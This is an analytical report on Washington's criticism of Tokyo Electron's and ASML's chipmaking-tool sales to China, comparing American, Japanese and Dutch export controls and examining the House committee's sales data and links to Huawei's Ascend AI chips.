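# Washington's criticism of Tokyo Electron and allied chipmaking-tool sales to China

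## How American, Japanese and Dutch rules on chipmaking tools differ

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the machines that make advanced computer chips, including the chips that train and run AI models. Three of the five leading makers of these machines, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are American. The other two, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands, sell mainly under their own governments' export laws. Analysts and lawmakers in Washington argue that the Japanese and Dutch rules are looser, and that Chinese chipmakers therefore buy from Tokyo Electron and ASML what the American firms may not sell them.

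Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has developed the argument in papers since 2023. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, took it up in October 2025 in *Selling the Forges of the Future*. All five toolmakers gave the committee information. It found that Tokyo Electron's and ASML's sales to US-restricted Chinese companies had grown while American sales to such companies shrank. The committee criticised what American, Dutch and Japanese law allows, and did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking it.

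Other critics worry more about American business. Lofgren and Padilla (2024), Democrats in the House and Senate, wrote to the Commerce Department that one-sided controls were costing American toolmakers revenue that funds their research. They asked the department to get allies to match existing American controls before tightening them again.

### The machines and their makers

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips layer by layer on a silicon wafer. For a typical layer, one machine deposits a thin film and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, and a developer washes part of it away. An etching machine then cuts the pattern into the film below, and other machines clean and inspect the wafer before the cycle starts again. A fab cannot make up for missing etching machines with more lithography machines, so it needs all of the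 main suppliers or close substitutes.

The five toolmakers hold an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the market. ASML dominates lithography and alone makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. KLA makes inspection and measurement tools. Applied Materials makes tools for most steps other than lithography, coating and developing. Tokyo Electron sells machines for coating and developing, etching, deposition and cleaning, and competes directly with Lam in the last three. Because of this overlap, the difference in rules matters more for Tokyo Electron than for ASML. When an American rule stops Lam from selling an etching machine, the customer can buy from Tokyo Electron instead, whereas no American firm makes a rival to ASML's main product.

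The US rules of 2022 defined advanced chips as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, short-term memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres and below, and storage memory (NAND) with 128 or more layers. AI chips are logic chips of this class, and they also need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking DRAM chips.

### From October 2022 to the exemption of December 2024

The American rules of 7 October 2022 required a licence to export 11 types of machine, used only to make advanced chips, to any buyer in China. Chinese-owned fabs face a "presumption of denial", which in practice is a ban. Many more types of machine can make both older and advanced chips. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023), by Allen and Emily Benson, describes the rules and calls these machines node-agnostic, a node being a generation of chip technology. Under the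 2022 rules, they could still be sold freely to China unless the buying facility itself made advanced chips.

The Biden administration restricted American sales of chipmaking tools to China before it looked for partners. In late January 2023 it reached a deal with Japan and the Netherlands, which some officials preferred to call an understanding. None of the three governments published the terms. Allen and Benson inferred that the allies had promised to stop their companies from selling China the types of machine that American firms no longer could, and to withhold advanced lithography equipment. At the time, the two were confident that allied companies would not fill the gap left by American firms.

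Japan and the Netherlands both announced new controls in March 2023. Japan began to require licences for 23 categories of tool in July, and the Netherlands began enforcing its own list in September. By the end of the year, the Dutch government had restricted the three best models of ASML's immersion lithography machines, the generation below EUV. Chinese fabs used the months of warning to buy more tools. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) cites a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data that put China's tool imports for June and July 2023 at $5 billion, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

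On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department added 140 companies to its Entity List, the register of foreign organisations to which exports usually need a licence. It also widened the foreign direct product rule, through which the United States claims authority over goods that never enter its territory. The older version covers foreign-made items produced directly from American technology or software, or with equipment that is itself a direct product of either. The 2024 version adds chipmaking tools that contain any amount of "U.S.-origin" chips. A chip counts as U.S.-origin if a fab made it with American machines, and nearly every fab has some. Since chipmaking tools contain chips, the rule could cover almost any of them, including an etching machine that Tokyo Electron builds in Japan from Japanese parts.

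The department exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption depends on where a tool is made, so it does not cover tools made by a Japanese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. South Korea is not exempt either, because American officials judged that it had no equivalent controls. Washington can withdraw the exemption, and the House committee wants it to do so if the allies do not align their controls with American ones. The MATCH Act, a bill from April 2026, would attach a timetable to that threat.

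### Four kinds of control

Allen and Goldston's survey compares the allies' legal powers with the American ones and sorts export controls by what triggers the need for a licence. A list-based control depends on the item, and an end-user control depends on the buyer. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will make with the item, even if the item is not on any list. A services control applies to work, such as an engineer's visit to a fab, and can apply even when the machine the engineer works on is not controlled.

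| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| List-based | Used, and can single out China | Law permits national additions; used for chipmaking tools since July 2023 | Law permits national additions; used for chipmaking tools since September 2023 |
| End-user | Entity List, including Chinese chipmakers | A list tied to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | No list; officials weigh the buyer in each licence decision |
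| End-use | Any item for advanced-chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, cyber-surveillance |
| Services | US citizens and firms need a licence to support advanced-chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |

Only the first row of the table shows a legal power suited to this case for Japan and the Netherlands. Japan's power comes from Article 48 of its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which lets the government require a licence when an export would obstruct "international peace and security". The Dutch power comes from Article 9 of the European Union's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights.

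The rows for end use and services don't show that the countries interpret their rules differently. The United States also ties its services control to weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 it applied that control to chips by declaring that help with advanced chip production could amount to support for such weapons. The allies have not adopted that interpretation. Allen and Benson suspected in 2023 that Washington stressed the link to nuclear weapons partly to remind the Dutch that they could invoke it too.

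### The alleged gaps

Critics complain most often that the allies' rules do not name restricted buyers. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that neither ally would impose anything like the US Entity List, so their companies could keep selling China things that American competitors could not. He added that the allies would not stop their citizens from helping advanced fabs, and would not control goods specifically because China's own toolmakers wanted them. Licensing may also be more lenient. Reuters reported in July 2023, as Allen and Goldston note, that Japan would not presume that licence applications should be denied, even for the machines on its list.

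Node-agnostic tools go uncontrolled for a related reason. A government that controls only listed machines, and lists only those for advanced production, leaves all other machines uncontrolled, even when the buyer is an advanced fab. The American rules leave a smaller gap, because they let any Chinese fab outside the restrictions buy node-agnostic machines without a licence. The House committee objects to that gap too, and wants country-wide controls on every machine that handles 300-millimetre wafers, the large format.

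The rules also differ on servicing, which covers the calibration, repairs, software updates and spare parts that a tool needs for as long as it runs. In April 2024, the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing machines that Chinese firms had bought before the Dutch controls took effect (Fortune, 2024). By October, according to the online magazine Domino Theory, Washington had persuaded the Netherlands to regulate servicing and wanted Japan to do the same. It is hard to tell how far the Dutch change went. The House committee noted a year later that ASML still had a repair centre in Beijing and that most of its exports to China needed no American approval.

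The criticism that allies are slow to update their controls rests on the Wassenaar Arrangement, on which most allied control lists are based. Adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. The criticism fits the period before 2023 better than the years since, because Japan and the Netherlands now add tools on their own authority. Domino Theory points out that Japan's controls on 23 categories of tools came three months before similar American restrictions in October 2023. In September 2024, Japan added the technology for gate-all-around transistors, a newer chip design, within days of the United States.

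Allen and Goldston also worry about controls that cover only exports from a country's own territory. They write that when Japan restricted exports of certain chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms kept supplying them by moving production to subsidiaries there. A toolmaker would find this harder today because the American rule of December 2024 covers many machines from countries without an exemption.

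In a letter of 15 October 2024, the House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, raised these complaints with Japan's ambassador, Shigeo Yamada. The Japan Times (2024) reported their warning that, if Tokyo did nothing, the United States might restrict Japanese firms directly or deny US chip subsidies to any toolmaker with Chinese customers. They rejected the argument that controls had materially hurt firms such as Tokyo Electron. Domino Theory interpreted the letter as implying a broader demand than the administration's, covering equipment for mature chips, which American export controls expressly excluded. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also corresponded privately with the Dutch ambassador.

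### One etching machine, two sellers

Suppose Lam and Tokyo Electron offer etching machines of the same capability, Lam's built in the United States and Tokyo Electron's in Japan. Both machines are node-agnostic, so neither is on the American or Japanese list of advanced tools.

The first customer is a fab on the Entity List that makes 14-nanometre logic chips, as some facilities of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, do. Lam needs a licence and should expect a refusal. Tokyo Electron needs no Japanese licence, because Japan's controls are based on the type of machine and this one is not listed. It needs no American licence either, because the 33-country exemption covers it. It may therefore sell the machine unless the fab is on Japan's weapons-related list or the machine is one of the few for which Japan restricts particular buyers.

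American applications to supply listed companies sometimes succeed. The House committee found that the Commerce Department approved 110 of one toolmaker's 196 applications to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates between 2021 and 2024, though very likely not for advanced tools.

The second customer is an unlisted fab that makes 28-nanometre chips. Both companies may sell to it without a licence, so Japan's rules are no looser than America's in this case. The fab might later pass the machine to an advanced plant, or use it to make finer chips than regulators thought possible. The House committee warns of both risks, but they would remain even if Japan copied today's American rules in full.

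Lam and Tokyo Electron may both service their installed machines at the 28-nanometre fab. At the listed fab, Lam needs a licence to service any machine, even one it sold lawfully years earlier. Tokyo Electron's engineers may keep working there, and the company may ship any spare part that is not itself on Japan's list.

Lam had to leave its machines behind at YMTC, China's leading maker of NAND memory, in late 2022. Lofgren and Padilla write that Lam had until then held a world monopoly on certain etching machines for memory chips, and that Tokyo Electron, which also worked in the fab, very quickly developed a replacement. They give no source for this, and both represent California, Lam's home state. If they are right, the controls gave an existing rival a sale and also a reason to build a competing product. Allen and Benson had called that second outcome a "policy disaster" to avoid at all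 costs.

### The reply on the law

Japanese officials think a rule can work without naming a country. One told Reuters, in remarks quoted by Domino Theory, that "all you need to do is control the item." Japan's licence requirement formally applies to every destination, and Dutch ministers also describe their policy as country-neutral. For a listed machine, this can work as well as a ban on sales to China if officials refuse the licence. It works badly for ordinary machines, because to control a common etching tool this way, Japan would have to require licences, at least on paper, for sales to Taiwan and the United States as well.

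The allies also consider the buyer more than some of the criticism suggests. Allen and Goldston found no public end-user controls on Chinese chip firms in Japan or the Netherlands, yet the House committee states that both countries restrict specified ASML and Tokyo Electron tools by end user. Both can be true, because a ministry that considers the buyer in each licence application can refuse an advanced fab without publishing a list. Van Gerven reported in *US wants to ban more Chinese firms* (2024) that an American official asked the Dutch in June 2024 to add 11 Chinese fabs to five that already could not buy ASML's advanced immersion machines. However, the House committee credits the US government, rather than the Dutch, with the licence requirement that keeps one older ASML model from selected advanced fabs.

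Dutch and Japanese law limits what the ministries can do, though less than it first appears. The Netherlands has no law for an entity list, and EU sanctions on a named company need the consent of all member states. Japan's end-user list covers weapons and certain military uses. But Allen and Goldston argue that missing legal powers cannot fully explain the differences from American rules, since both governments found the authority for new controls in existing laws. Either government could add machines to its control list under those laws. Blacklisting SMIC or calling engineers home would require either new legislation or adopting the American view that advanced chips are a matter of weapons of mass destruction.

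Both allies have lengthened their control lists. In January 2025 Japan announced plans to add 21 items, including advanced chipmaking tools, and put 42 more entities on its end-user list. The Dutch extended their list to more measuring and testing equipment from April 2025. Washington remained dissatisfied. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) cited reports that ASML would start shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year, and Moolenaar (2026) asked the State Department to help prepare "a unilateral backstop". TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026), a market research firm's overview from July, still found that the three countries differed in their equipment lists, their definitions of end users and their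 limits on maintenance.

The United States broadened its rules in 2025 but suspended the change after about six weeks. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department's export-control office, published the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to any company that listed firms own by half or more. In the etching example, the rule would have widened the gap between Lam and Tokyo Electron, because Lam would have needed a licence for the 28-nanometre fab if SMIC owned half of it, while Tokyo Electron in most cases would not. The bureau suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

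## What the companies' sales records show

If the allied rules leave a gap, Tokyo Electron and ASML should be selling more to blacklisted Chinese chipmakers while American firms sell less. Toolmakers publish their sales by region but rarely by customer, so outsiders could not easily check this until the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the five companies for their records.

The committee wrote to the five companies in November 2024 and spent 11 months on the inquiry. It received revenue figures for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, details of each company's 30 largest customers in China, and some data on export licences. In *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025), the committee rebuked Lam for missing agreed deadlines, though it later wrote that all five companies had cooperated. Before publication, each company could comment on the findings about it.

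The committee assumed that the figures were accurate. Tokyo Electron and the other four companies each said that they had fully complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. The committee did not test these statements because it did not look for illegal sales.

### Sales to China as a whole

The five companies sold $38 billion of tools and services to chip plants in China in fiscal 2024. That was 39 percent of their combined revenue and 66 percent more than in 2022. State-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of those sales.

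Some of the toolmakers told the committee that customers outside China cut their investment in 2023, and that the companies made up for the lost revenue by shipping Chinese orders that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. The committee's totals fit this account. The five companies' combined revenue grew by only about 6 percent in two years, from roughly $92 billion to $97.5 billion, while their sales to China rose by about $15 billion, so their sales outside China must have fallen by about $9 billion. Lower demand elsewhere explains why the toolmakers had machines available for China, but does not explain which Chinese companies received them.

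American firms depended on China about as much as foreign ones. According to the committee's figures in Caixin Global's *US house panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to china* (2025), China accounted for 44 percent of 2024 revenue at Tokyo Electron and 36 percent at both ASML and Applied Materials. California Insider's *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China's Chipmaking Industry* adds 44 percent for KLA and 42 percent for Lam. Combined with the committee's revenue figures, these shares imply that the three American firms sold about $21 billion to China and the two foreign firms about $17 billion, a little under 40 percent of revenue for each group.

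### Sales to companies already restricted

The difference appears in sales to particular buyers. The committee counted a Chinese company as restricted if it or a known affiliate was on any of three American lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that bars Americans from certain investments, and a Defense Department list of companies tied to China's military. Only the Entity List restricts exports.

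In fiscal 2024, Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion to companies already restricted when they bought, and ASML sold $2.98 billion. These sales made up about 9 percent of each firm's worldwide revenue. The three American firms together sold $786 million to such companies, or 1.5 percent of the firms' combined revenue.

Two years earlier, in 2022, the American total was larger than the foreign total. The committee reports that the American total fell by 56 percent over those two years, which implies that it started at about $1.8 billion. The foreign total more than tripled over the same period, so it must have started below $1.4 billion.

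Part of the tripling occurred because the lists grew. Washington put YMTC, the memory maker, on the Entity List in December 2022. A toolmaker that sold YMTC the same amount every year would show almost no restricted sales to it in 2022 and a full year's worth in 2024. The committee also counted sales to a fixed group, the companies restricted as of February 2025, and found that Tokyo Electron's and ASML's sales to that group had greatly increased too. Sales did grow, but by less than the tripling suggests.

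The American decline is less certain because the committee contradicts itself. In a footnote, it describes American sales to companies restricted at the time of sale as roughly steady, growing 16 percent over two years. The committee may have swapped the two ways of counting in that note. The 56 percent fall depends on whether it did, but the dollar amounts for 2024 do not.

ASML accounts for most of the foreign total and has little American competition. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is therefore roughly the most that American companies could have lost to foreign rivals in restricted sales that year. The actual loss was probably smaller, because Applied Materials sells nothing that competes with Tokyo Electron's coating and developing machines. For critics who want to stop Chinese fabs from getting equipment at all, ASML's $2.98 billion matters just as much.

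After the Dutch controls of late 2023, Chinese buyers shifted to an older ASML machine. Their orders for two of the three restricted immersion models fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i, which most Chinese fabs could still buy, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China bought 70 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2022. The buyers said the older machines were for mature chips, but the committee notes that the NXT:1980i can also make 7-nanometre chips, apparently with poor efficiency and yield.

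Five of the restricted companies were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of every toolmaker, including the American ones, so being a large customer of a foreign toolmaker does not by itself set the restricted companies apart. The five were SMIC's Beijing company, YMTC, and three newer chipmakers, SwaySure, PST and SiEn, which the committee ties to the electronics company Huawei. PXW, a Huawei-linked maker of advanced logic chips that has been restricted since December 2022, stands out more clearly because it was a top customer of only Tokyo Electron and ASML. The ranking covers 2022 to 2024 together, so some of the sales to PXW may have come before the restriction.

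### Buyers that Washington listed later

Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion was 21.3 percent of its revenue from China, which implies total sales to China of about $5.8 billion. Companies that were restricted by February 2025 accounted for 51.3 percent of that total, or about $3 billion. The difference between the $3 billion and the $1.23 billion, about $1.7 billion, came from buyers that Washington had not yet listed when they bought. SwaySure and PST, for example, joined the Entity List only in December 2024.

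Lam and KLA, both American, together drew 20 percent of their worldwide 2024 revenue from companies that were restricted by February 2025, about the same share as ASML and Tokyo Electron, at 19 percent. If only companies restricted at the time of sale are counted, the American share drops to 2 percent and the foreign share to 9 percent. The committee left out Applied Materials, which had supplied its data on a different basis. American firms were therefore no more cautious than foreign ones about selling to these customers before they were listed. They mostly stopped after a listing because they had to, while Tokyo Electron and ASML could continue.

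Lam is the best comparison for Tokyo Electron, since the two make many of the same machines. The committee gives these shares of each company's revenue from China:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lam: buyers restricted at the time of sale | 29% | 7% |
| Lam: buyers restricted by February 2025 | 39% | 59% |
| Tokyo Electron: buyers restricted at the time of sale | 24.6% | 21.3% |
| Tokyo Electron: buyers restricted by February 2025 | 47.2% | 51.3% |

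Lam's sales to companies already under restriction fell from about $1.3 billion to $400 million, while its sales to the wider group rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. In 2024, Lam sold more to the wider group than Tokyo Electron did, and nearly twice as much to the companies not yet listed.

The committee says Lam "may have shifted" sales from listed companies to substitutes that were taking over the same work. The Tokyo Electron figures are a reason for caution, because its sales also shifted, though much less sharply, towards companies that Washington listed later, and Japanese law gave it little reason to switch customers. Spending by new fabs would have produced some of that shift at any toolmaker. Lam's shift is so large that substitution probably explains part of it, but the revenue data don't show whether a customer replaced SMIC or YMTC or was simply growing.

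### American licences for SMIC

Washington permitted some sales to restricted companies. When the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it said it would normally deny export licences only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and would review applications for everything else case by case.

The toolmaker that filed 196 applications to supply SMIC received 110 approvals and 22 denials. The department returned another 32 without action, and 32 were still pending. Another toolmaker filed 66 applications up to September 2024, of which the department approved 39, denied 5 and returned 13, with 9 pending. Counting only approvals and denials, the approval rate was 83 percent for the first company and 89 percent for the second.

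The committee did not name the two companies, and they are not necessarily both American, since ASML, a Dutch company, also applies for American licences for some goods. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for several licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. The department had approved none of them by the time of the committee's review.

The American approvals were probably not for advanced machines, but they still complicate Washington's complaint that its allies are too lax. To match American practice towards SMIC in those years, Japan would have had to review Tokyo Electron's sales to the company, but it could have approved most of them.

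### What the figures leave out

The committee's "2024" covers different periods for different companies. Tokyo Electron's fiscal 2024 ran from April 2023 to March 2024, and a check of the numbers confirms that the committee used this period. According to Alpha Spread's *Tokyo Electron Ltd*, a summary of an investor call, the company expected sales to rise 31 percent to 2.4 trillion yen the following year. That puts fiscal 2024 sales at about 1.83 trillion yen, or $13 billion at the committee's exchange rate. The $5.8 billion in sales to China is 44 percent of that total, the same share the committee gives.

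ASML's fiscal year ended in December 2024, nine months after Tokyo Electron's, so their figures overlap for only three months. Tokyo Electron's figures also include the spring of 2023, when Chinese fabs were hurrying to buy before Japan's controls began in July. For four of the five toolmakers, fiscal 2024 ended before Washington listed SwaySure and PST. If those listings had come a year earlier, Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion would have been larger, and the American total might have been even smaller.

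Exchange rates matter less. The committee converted yen at 0.0071 dollars and euros at 1.14 dollars throughout. At the weaker yen rate quoted in Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026), Tokyo Electron's restricted sales would be $1.1 billion instead of $1.23 billion.

More seriously, the revenue figures do not show which machines the restricted companies bought or what they made with them. The revenue may come from an etching machine for an advanced line, a spare part, or a technician's visit to an old line. Before the inquiry began, Tokyo Electron told investors that China accounted for more than 40 percent of its sales in fiscal 2024 and attributed this to Chinese investment in mature chips, according to AllMind's transcript, *TOELY Q4 2024 Earnings Call*. That may well explain most of the sales, but it does not establish how SMIC and YMTC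 used their purchases, because both run advanced lines and could equip them with tools that work for both mature and advanced chips.

The figures for early 2025 are the least reliable because the committee extrapolated a full year from a few months of data. On those figures, Tokyo Electron's and ASML's sales to restricted companies appear to have fallen below their 2024 levels but stayed above their 2022 levels. A fall is surprising because the lists of restricted companies had just grown. The committee could not tell whether the two toolmakers had cut back, paused while they adjusted to the new listings, or delayed some sales until later in the year.

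### Tokyo Electron's sales to China since 2024

In January to March 2025, China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell by 8.4 percentage points from the previous quarter, to 34.3 percent. According to AllMind's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, the company explained that it had shipped some orders early, in the previous quarter, and that investment by "emerging customers" in China had peaked. New fabs such as SwaySure would fit the company's description of emerging customers.

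AllMind reports that the share recovered to 38.6 percent in April to June 2025, then declined again. For the year to March 2026 it was 34.1 percent, according to the investment analysts at Envalith. The company had forecast a steeper drop, to 30 percent. In the last quarter of that year, January to March 2026, the share was 27 percent, compared with 50 percent in April to June 2024. Both figures are from 齐 (2026), *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%*, a Chinese summary of a Nikkei Asia report.

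China's share of a company's sales can fall even when the amount sold there holds steady. In the year to March 2026, Tokyo Electron sold about 830 billion yen of equipment and services to China, slightly more than the roughly 810 billion in the year that the committee studied. Its sales to China had risen well above that level in between, and the Nikkei report describes a real decline afterwards. Combined sales to China by Tokyo Electron and two other Japanese makers of wafer-processing tools, Screen and Kokusai Electric, fell by almost 20 percent in the year to March 2026.

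The Nikkei report stresses competition from Chinese toolmakers as the cause, while TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025) attributes the decline to American export controls. Growth elsewhere has also shrunk China's share. Tokyo Electron's finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, expected equipment for advanced chips to reach nearly 40 percent of sales, enough to make up for the loss in China. In October 2026 the company forecast that operating profit would rise 87 percent, which Reuters attributed to demand from the AI boom.

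The published shares cover all buyers in China, so they don't show whether sales to restricted companies have also fallen. A company's China share is also a poor guide to the rules it works under. Lam says that American licence rules have already cost it revenue in China, yet China supplied 35 percent of its sales in the quarter that ended on 27 September 2026, up from 26 percent in the quarter before, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). That exceeds the 27 percent Tokyo Electron recorded at the start of the year under the looser Japanese rules.

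## Whether the tools have become AI chips

Tokyo Electron and ASML sold about $4.2 billion of equipment and services to restricted Chinese companies in fiscal 2024. Most chips are unrelated to AI, however, and a machine adds to China's supply of AI chips only if a fab installs it on an advanced line and uses that line to make AI processors or their memory.

### What etching and deposition contribute

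China cannot buy ASML's EUV machines, so its fabs make fine features with older immersion machines. These can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in a single exposure, while the tightest lines on a 7-nanometre chip are 30 to 40 nanometres apart. Fabs make up the difference by repeating steps, a technique called multipatterning. In one version, the fab prints guide lines, deposits a thin film over them and etches the film away except on the sides of each guide. It then removes the guides, leaving two lines of film in place of each one, at half the original spacing. A second round halves the spacing again. In another version, the fab exposes the wafer several times with shifted patterns, coating, developing and etching it each time.

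Tokyo Electron sells machines for all of these steps except exposure. ASML told the House Select Committee on the CCP that a fab using immersion machines could reach 3 to 5 nanometres only if it also had advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that even then the yield (the share of chips that work) would probably be too low to be profitable. ASML has an interest in saying this, because it makes the company's machines look less dangerous. But the research group Epoch AI also writes that further multipatterning would slow SMIC's production and raise its costs, and expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade.

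High-bandwidth memory needs the same kinds of machine. The manufacturer etches thousands of tiny holes through each DRAM chip and fills them with metal so that signals can travel up and down the stack of chips. One test American rules use to class a DRAM chip as advanced is whether it has more than 3,000 of these connections. The technology site Wccftech reports that CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, is short of the equipment that turns ordinary DRAM into high-bandwidth memory.

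### Huawei's output and its memory

Huawei designs the Ascend, the leading Chinese AI chip. The House committee cited estimates of Ascend production in 2025 that ranged from at most 200,000 chips, according to the US government, to 800,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. It compared these with the more than 14 million AI chips that American companies would produce and deploy in the United States that year, many of them two to four times as powerful as Huawei's best. The committee saw memory as the bottleneck. On the highest estimate, Huawei's output would fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if the memory shortage continued.

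Output has grown instead. Epoch AI now estimates it at 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia this year. Huawei expects its AI-chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). But the company admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand, Peddie reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

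Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, with an upper bound of 6 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had earlier estimated about 4 percent, even assuming Huawei would make 2 million chips.

Huawei got around the memory shortage partly by using other memory. Epoch AI divides its estimate for 2026 as follows:

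| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | High-bandwidth memory from Samsung stockpiles, or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only 16 percent of the chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. The older 910C depends on foreign memory, which has reduced its output. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report of a plan to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, well above Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out this year, which would leave Huawei dependent on CXMT and smugglers.

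CXMT is expanding from a low base. Epoch AI reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that the company will raise its capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Hess (2026) reported in October, in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, that yields had reached only 20 to 30 percent, which means most of the output is still defective.

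Processors are less scarce. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026. The news site The Decoder reported that part of that capacity would be enough for millions of Ascends a year. The House committee, by contrast, wrote that China's advanced logic capacity had expanded little since 2020. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. At that pace, a machine installed in December 2026 would add no finished chips until about August 2027.

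If memory is the bottleneck, another etching machine at SMIC would have added few AI chips in 2026, while one at CXMT, whose memory Huawei needs most, might have added more. Sales to YMTC matter less directly, because it mainly makes storage memory, which is not part of an AI chip. CXMT was not on the Entity List when the House committee published its report, although American rules already restricted supplies for its advanced production. Four of the five toolmakers counted CXMT as a customer, and all five, including the American firms, sold to a sister company that Washington had not restricted.

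SMIC's equipment should matter more later. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 memory will be less scarce and the weakness of each Ascend chip will hold Huawei back more. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. More multipatterning is one way to narrow that gap.

### Tracing a machine to a chip

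Linking a particular Tokyo Electron machine to an Ascend chip would require knowing which fab received the machine, whether it runs on an advanced line, and which chips that line makes. Delivery and service records could show where the machine is, and the fab's production records could show what it processes. A teardown, in which specialists open a finished chip, can often reveal who made its parts. Neither Allen nor the House committee has published such a chain of evidence for any machine.

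The committee comes closest to linking the tools to AI chips when it says that fabs tied to Huawei have used American, Dutch and Japanese equipment to build Huawei's chips. It cites no source for this, names no machine and does not say that the chips were for AI. Allen wrote in 2024 only that Chinese firms were probably trying to use uncontrolled node-agnostic tools in advanced production. A toolmaker may not know whether its machines are used this way. Allen (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that there was reason to suspect that some Chinese firms had deceived American suppliers to get advice on advanced chipmaking.

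Huawei's best-known Ascend chip, the 910C, is poor evidence for the critics. A teardown of the 910C, the company's leading chip in 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. None of these parts came from a Chinese fab, so the chip is evidence that Huawei got around controls on chips rather than that it benefited from loose controls on tools.

The Ascend 950 is better evidence, because SMIC makes its processor dies. SMIC almost certainly needed foreign lithography to do so, as China had no commercially viable immersion machine of its own when the House committee reported. China has many foreign ones, including 270 ASML machines able to make 7-nanometre processors, according to *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026). *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026)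 reports a Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimate that up to 90 lithography machines may have arrived in a year, and describes China's own lithography as being at an early stage.

The inference is weaker for Tokyo Electron, though still reasonable. Of the five toolmakers, only Tokyo Electron sells coating and developing machines, which a fab needs for every exposure. For etching and deposition, SMIC could also be using machines from Lam, Applied Materials or Chinese suppliers. Tokyo Electron's equipment has probably helped make some Ascend 950s, but nobody has shown how many fewer Huawei would have if Tokyo Electron had stopped selling to SMIC.

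### What Allen found in the industry's figures

Allen examined the wider effects of the controls in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published in November 2024. He used the toolmakers' financial reports, the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers, American trade statistics, Chinese policy documents and industry interviews. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, funded the work.

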